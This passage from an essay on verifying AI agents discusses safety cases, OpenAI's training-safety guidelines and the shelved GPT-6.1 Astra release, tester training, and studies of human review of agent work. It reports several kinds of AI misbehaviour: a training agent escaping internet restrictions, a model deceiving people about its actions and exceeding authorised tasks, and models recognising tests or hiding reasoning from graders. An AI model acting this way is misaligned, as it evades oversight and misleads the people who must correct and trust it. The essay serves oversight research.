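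Leveson would rather require engineers to follow a set process, such as STPA, the hazard analysis she developed and Carlucci and colleagues used on coding agents. In a mailing-list message headed *NYTimes* (2014), she argued that people who have to follow a process don't get to choose which information to give a regulator, so confirmation bias doesn't arise. I think that overstates what a process can do, since people can carry out every step of a hazard analysis and still dismiss the hazards they don't want to find.

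The best reply to the objection about confirmation bias is that someone else should challenge the safety case. Wilkinson, who helped regulate North Sea oil platforms in the 1990s, agrees that the bias is a real danger and says this is why the British and Australian systems depend on rigorous challenge by a strong regulator. Leveson also points out that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe. Wilkinson replies that fixed rules have the same problem, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also found no support for Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates.

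Neither side has strong data, because major accidents are rare and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else that changed. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British system, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, but mixed views on whether they improved safety culture.

Researchers who work on safety cases mostly accept part of the objection. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only write a safety case at the end of a project, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that a case also examine why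 the system may be unsafe.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the system is not safe. That team has the easier task, because one strong doubt is enough. But a developer could look thorough by listing 50 weak doubts and answering them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" doubts and proposes that engineers record why they included each doubt, how serious it is and why they dismissed it, so reviewers can check the reasoning.

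Leveson's objection is more serious if the agent helps write its own case, because an agent whose goal is to get its edit accepted has an incentive to argue persuasively. The hospital should therefore let the agent supply the code and test logs, and have someone else write the argument and look for reasons to doubt it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making training safer. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards its successes. They don't cover use of the model inside or outside the company.

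The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what developers would have to do:

- Alignment: review the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders so that they penalise cheating. Developers should also track how often the model recognises tests, and set a level at which training stops. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could then learn to hide what it is doing.
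- Containment: have models from the training run attack the sandbox, and close the gaps they find. Developers should attack every service that the model could reach in the same way.
- Monitoring: watch the agents as they run, alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before it does harm. The records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter.

The automatic pause would address a known weakness. On September 20 an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. Anyone claiming in a safety case that staff would stop a run promptly would have to count this delay as evidence against the claim.

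In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi lists the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as the people who approve a run under the guidelines, and would add the board and some technical staff. Before a run, people would imagine how it might go wrong and write down their dissent. Afterwards, the company would investigate incidents and disclose its findings. thezvi thinks all this would be far better than current practice, but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

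That doubt seems fair. The guidelines are mostly a list of good precautions, and a safety case also needs an argument that they are enough. In the hospital's terms, OpenAI has described much of the evidence it would collect but still needs the claim that no other serious hazard exists.

### Decisions not to go ahead

The day before it published the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had or hadn't taken. It also did worse at staying within its authorised tasks, going beyond them without asking and sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

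OpenAI made this judgement itself. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. According to Mint, Jain said OpenAI had to weigh the new model's greater persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The evidence came from two internal evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name them, so outsiders couldn't repeat them or learn the threshold for passing. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but those results don't show whether OpenAI was right about the new model.

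Outside checks matter less when a company holds a model back than when it releases one. One serious doubt is enough to justify holding a model back, and if the doubt is mistaken, the public loses only a product. Justifying a release requires the whole safety argument to hold. OpenAI's decision not to release a model is therefore good evidence that it has a standard a model can fail, even at some commercial cost. thezvi thought the decision left Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with a clear lead. The decision is much weaker evidence that models that pass are safe enough.

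OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as hacking. Like "reasonably practicable", that phrase leaves plenty of room for judgement. British courts have interpreted "reasonably practicable" in published cases over decades, whereas OpenAI interprets its own phrase.

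OpenAI has since described a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. During research, the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company can therefore stop at several points, but everyone with the power to stop it belongs to OpenAI or its foundation.

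Anthropic, by contrast, decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can confirm a delay more easily than they can judge whether six weeks is long enough, which depends on what the company does with the time.

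On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems above an agreed level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman also warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. On their view, people would need to be able to follow what a system above a certain level was doing, even if it had a good record and was designed to follow human intentions.

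To decide when a model reaches a threshold, they suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. InfoCom reports two problems with this measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. For outsiders to check a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, such a body would need access to the models and test results, and staff who don't answer to the companies it checks.

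## What the people who verify these systems need to know

Anyone who checks a company's release decision needs the skill to judge the evidence as well as access to it. Even an old verification method can require new skills. Engineers have reviewed each other's code for decades, but the author was usually a colleague who understood the change and could answer questions about it. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, or may approve it without understanding it.

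### What testers learn now

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies software testers, released a new syllabus on testing AI in April 2026. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) allows 1,170 minutes of teaching, or about three days. Candidates must already hold the board's foundation certificate in ordinary testing, according to ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*.

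Much of the syllabus adapts ordinary testing. It covers test oracles, metamorphic testing, running two versions of a system on the same inputs, red teaming (in which testers act as attackers), and the difference between locked systems and ones that adapt. The longest chapter explains how machine learning works, and its exercise on neural networks uses a perceptron, one of the simplest kinds. No chapter or section heading mentions agents. Of the eight hands-on exercises, the closest to testing an agent is exploratory testing of a language model.

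The US Department of Defense has dealt more directly with systems that act on their own. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Two guidebooks followed, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). The September guidebook calls the challenges of removing human operators "novel" and recommends evaluating a system repeatedly as its capabilities grow. The department still trains its testers in a conventional sequence, with a foundational certificate before a practitioner one (*Test and Evaluation (T&E) Workforce Development*, 2026).

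*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) starts from established military practice and identifies four assumptions that agents make less reliable. These are roughly that people can specify the behaviour, the system stays stable, tested parts still work when combined, and people can supervise the result. The paper assesses current methods against the first three. It leaves supervision mostly to future research, because supervision depends on the operator as well as the system.

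### Six tasks compared

The table compares a conventional test engineer's work with that of someone verifying an agent. The marks are judgements, and the last column lists the source that best supports each one.

| Task | Conventional test engineer | Someone verifying an agent | Skill | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Turns users' needs into statements that a test can check | Does the same, and decides what the agent may do without asking | Carried over | Benthall and Clark |
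| Designing samples | Chooses enough inputs that resemble real use | Also finds out what the model thinks each test is for | Adapted | Hsu and Arnesen |
| Judging transcripts | Compares a result with the expected one | Reads a long record of actions, often with an AI's help | Adapted | Wijk and colleagues |
| Searching for misuse | Tries bad inputs and known attacks | Also tries to talk the agent into breaking its rules | Adapted | Dussa-Zieger and colleagues |
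| Assessing model internals | Reads the code | Measures or alters the model's internal activity | New | *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* |
| Deciding on release | Judges whether the evidence is good enough | Also decides when the evidence expires | Adapted | *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* |

Two of the marks are debatable. The skill of writing requirements carries over if, as Benthall and Clark argue, an agent is an application like any other. But someone who has only written requirements with one right answer will struggle with "escalate appropriately", an example from Mirto and colleagues. Assessing a model's internals is new to test engineers, though not to interpretability researchers. The syllabus also leaves its widest gap here, because building a perceptron is very poor preparation for finding out whether a large model detects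 tests and behaves differently in them.

### How well people check an agent's work

People are not very good at judging an agent's work, which is the task with the most evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault but passed the automatic checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

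In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the compulsory check, but this was often just rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. A test with a £20 charge and a £20 refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases people produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

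Ordinary programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The overall share of faults fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They may have learned to check better or just become suspicious; one said the results "made me think there might be a trap".

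People may not stay suspicious for long after they see an obvious fault. They fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent did a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it is worrying because a good agent's work is correct most of the time. The faults were also artificial and the stakes low, so people might take more care with a real product.

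Reviewers could save time by checking a short statement of what the code must do instead of the code itself. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 programmers, using assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a result breaks a rule. Participants accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

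One function returned the items that two lists share, without repeats. An incorrect assertion for it looked plausible but wrongly raised an error if a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, and more confident with poor explanations than with none.

People still have to check the specification, so this is a problem for the view that proof is enough. Formal methods specialists would probably check it better than these programmers, but most users of a tool like SEVerA won't be specialists.

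Records of an agent's actions are also hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, ordering a pizza, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to the basket when the agent had added two. The researchers then designed a clearer display, which helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When people missed an error with the new display, they were more confident that the agent was right.

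Careful reading also takes a long time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), annotators with at least five years' experience in AI needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps. At that speed, the 50 or so transcripts that reach a human at Anthropic each week would take about 26 hours to read, and the roughly 100,000 that its system flags for further automated review would take about 1,300 people working full-time. Anthropic's transcripts may be shorter or longer. Even after careful reading, experts are often unsure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent between 23 and 31 hours each looking for the decisive error in failed runs, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers.

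Reviewers get help from AI. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 first marked likely errors in failed runs that averaged 73 messages, and people then confirmed, moved or rejected each mark. This is sensible, but reviewers also have to know what kinds of error the AI tends to miss and look in places it didn't mark. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured extra work in a related task, finding that AI assistance increased the mental workload of people trying to understand code, whatever their experience. The paper attributes this to having to manage and check the assistant as well as read the code.

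### When there is more work than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review.

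| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

Humans approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. A reviewer may have read a change carefully before approving it this way, but nothing in the approval shows that they did.

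Quality did not obviously suffer. Developers made about 1.4 times as many changes that reversed an earlier one, but their total output grew faster, so the share of such changes fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

These data can't show that the code is as good as before. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient. A reversal happens only if somebody notices a problem, which may become less likely when fewer people read the code. The data end ten months after the target, so a fault that takes a year to surface wouldn't appear in them. Neither measure covers outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The data also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

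Public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in a large set from GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% at the start of 2024, so automation doesn't explain the whole difference.

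Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but the checks they described were largely the same for both.

Some companies are changing what they ask reviewers to do. In Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a consultant describes showing a client's experts a 2,500-word account of an old program, written by an agent. The experts skimmed the start and said it looked good. The consultant recommends asking experts to confirm or correct each business rule separately. Abnormal AI's *Make Every PR Prove Itself* describes agents that propose more than 200 changes a day and must attach evidence that each one works, such as a screenshot, though one early screenshot showed a blank page. Neither company reports how many faults its reviewers still miss.

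### A short course or a separate discipline

A safety engineer can probably learn the AI-specific part. Most of the six tasks are adaptations of familiar ones, and hazard analysis carries over well. The people who found the hidden faults worked as good testers always have, by thinking of a way the code could be wrong and trying it. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) fits work with agents into an existing skills framework for the computing industry, from junior staff to those who set strategy, and argues that the new role expands the framework without replacing it. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) likewise keeps computer science as the foundation and gives more weight to specification and evaluation. Both are proposals, and neither shows that people trained this way catch more faults.

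The case for a separate discipline is that those experiments involved faults with known answers and agents that weren't trying to hide anything. Someone verifying a frontier model may have to judge whether it recognised a test, whether its written reasoning omits something important, and whether a probe has found information that the model uses. The right answers may change with each new model, so this person has to keep up with research that most test engineers never read, and three days of training won't be enough. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) argues that even the latest curriculum guidelines don't specify the verification skills needed to supervise agents.

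Which reading is right probably depends on the system. A shop that uses somebody else's model to handle complaints mainly needs people who can set limits, design samples and judge decisions, which an experienced tester could learn to do. A developer whose model helps to build its successor also needs specialists who can examine the model itself, and safety engineers to look for faults those specialists might miss in the procedures around it, such as a slow stop command. The specialists and the engineers each have to know enough to question the other's evidence.

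None of these studies compared safety engineers who had taken a short course with AI specialists. Researchers could give both groups the same agent transcripts, with faults planted in some of them, and record which faults each group missed.
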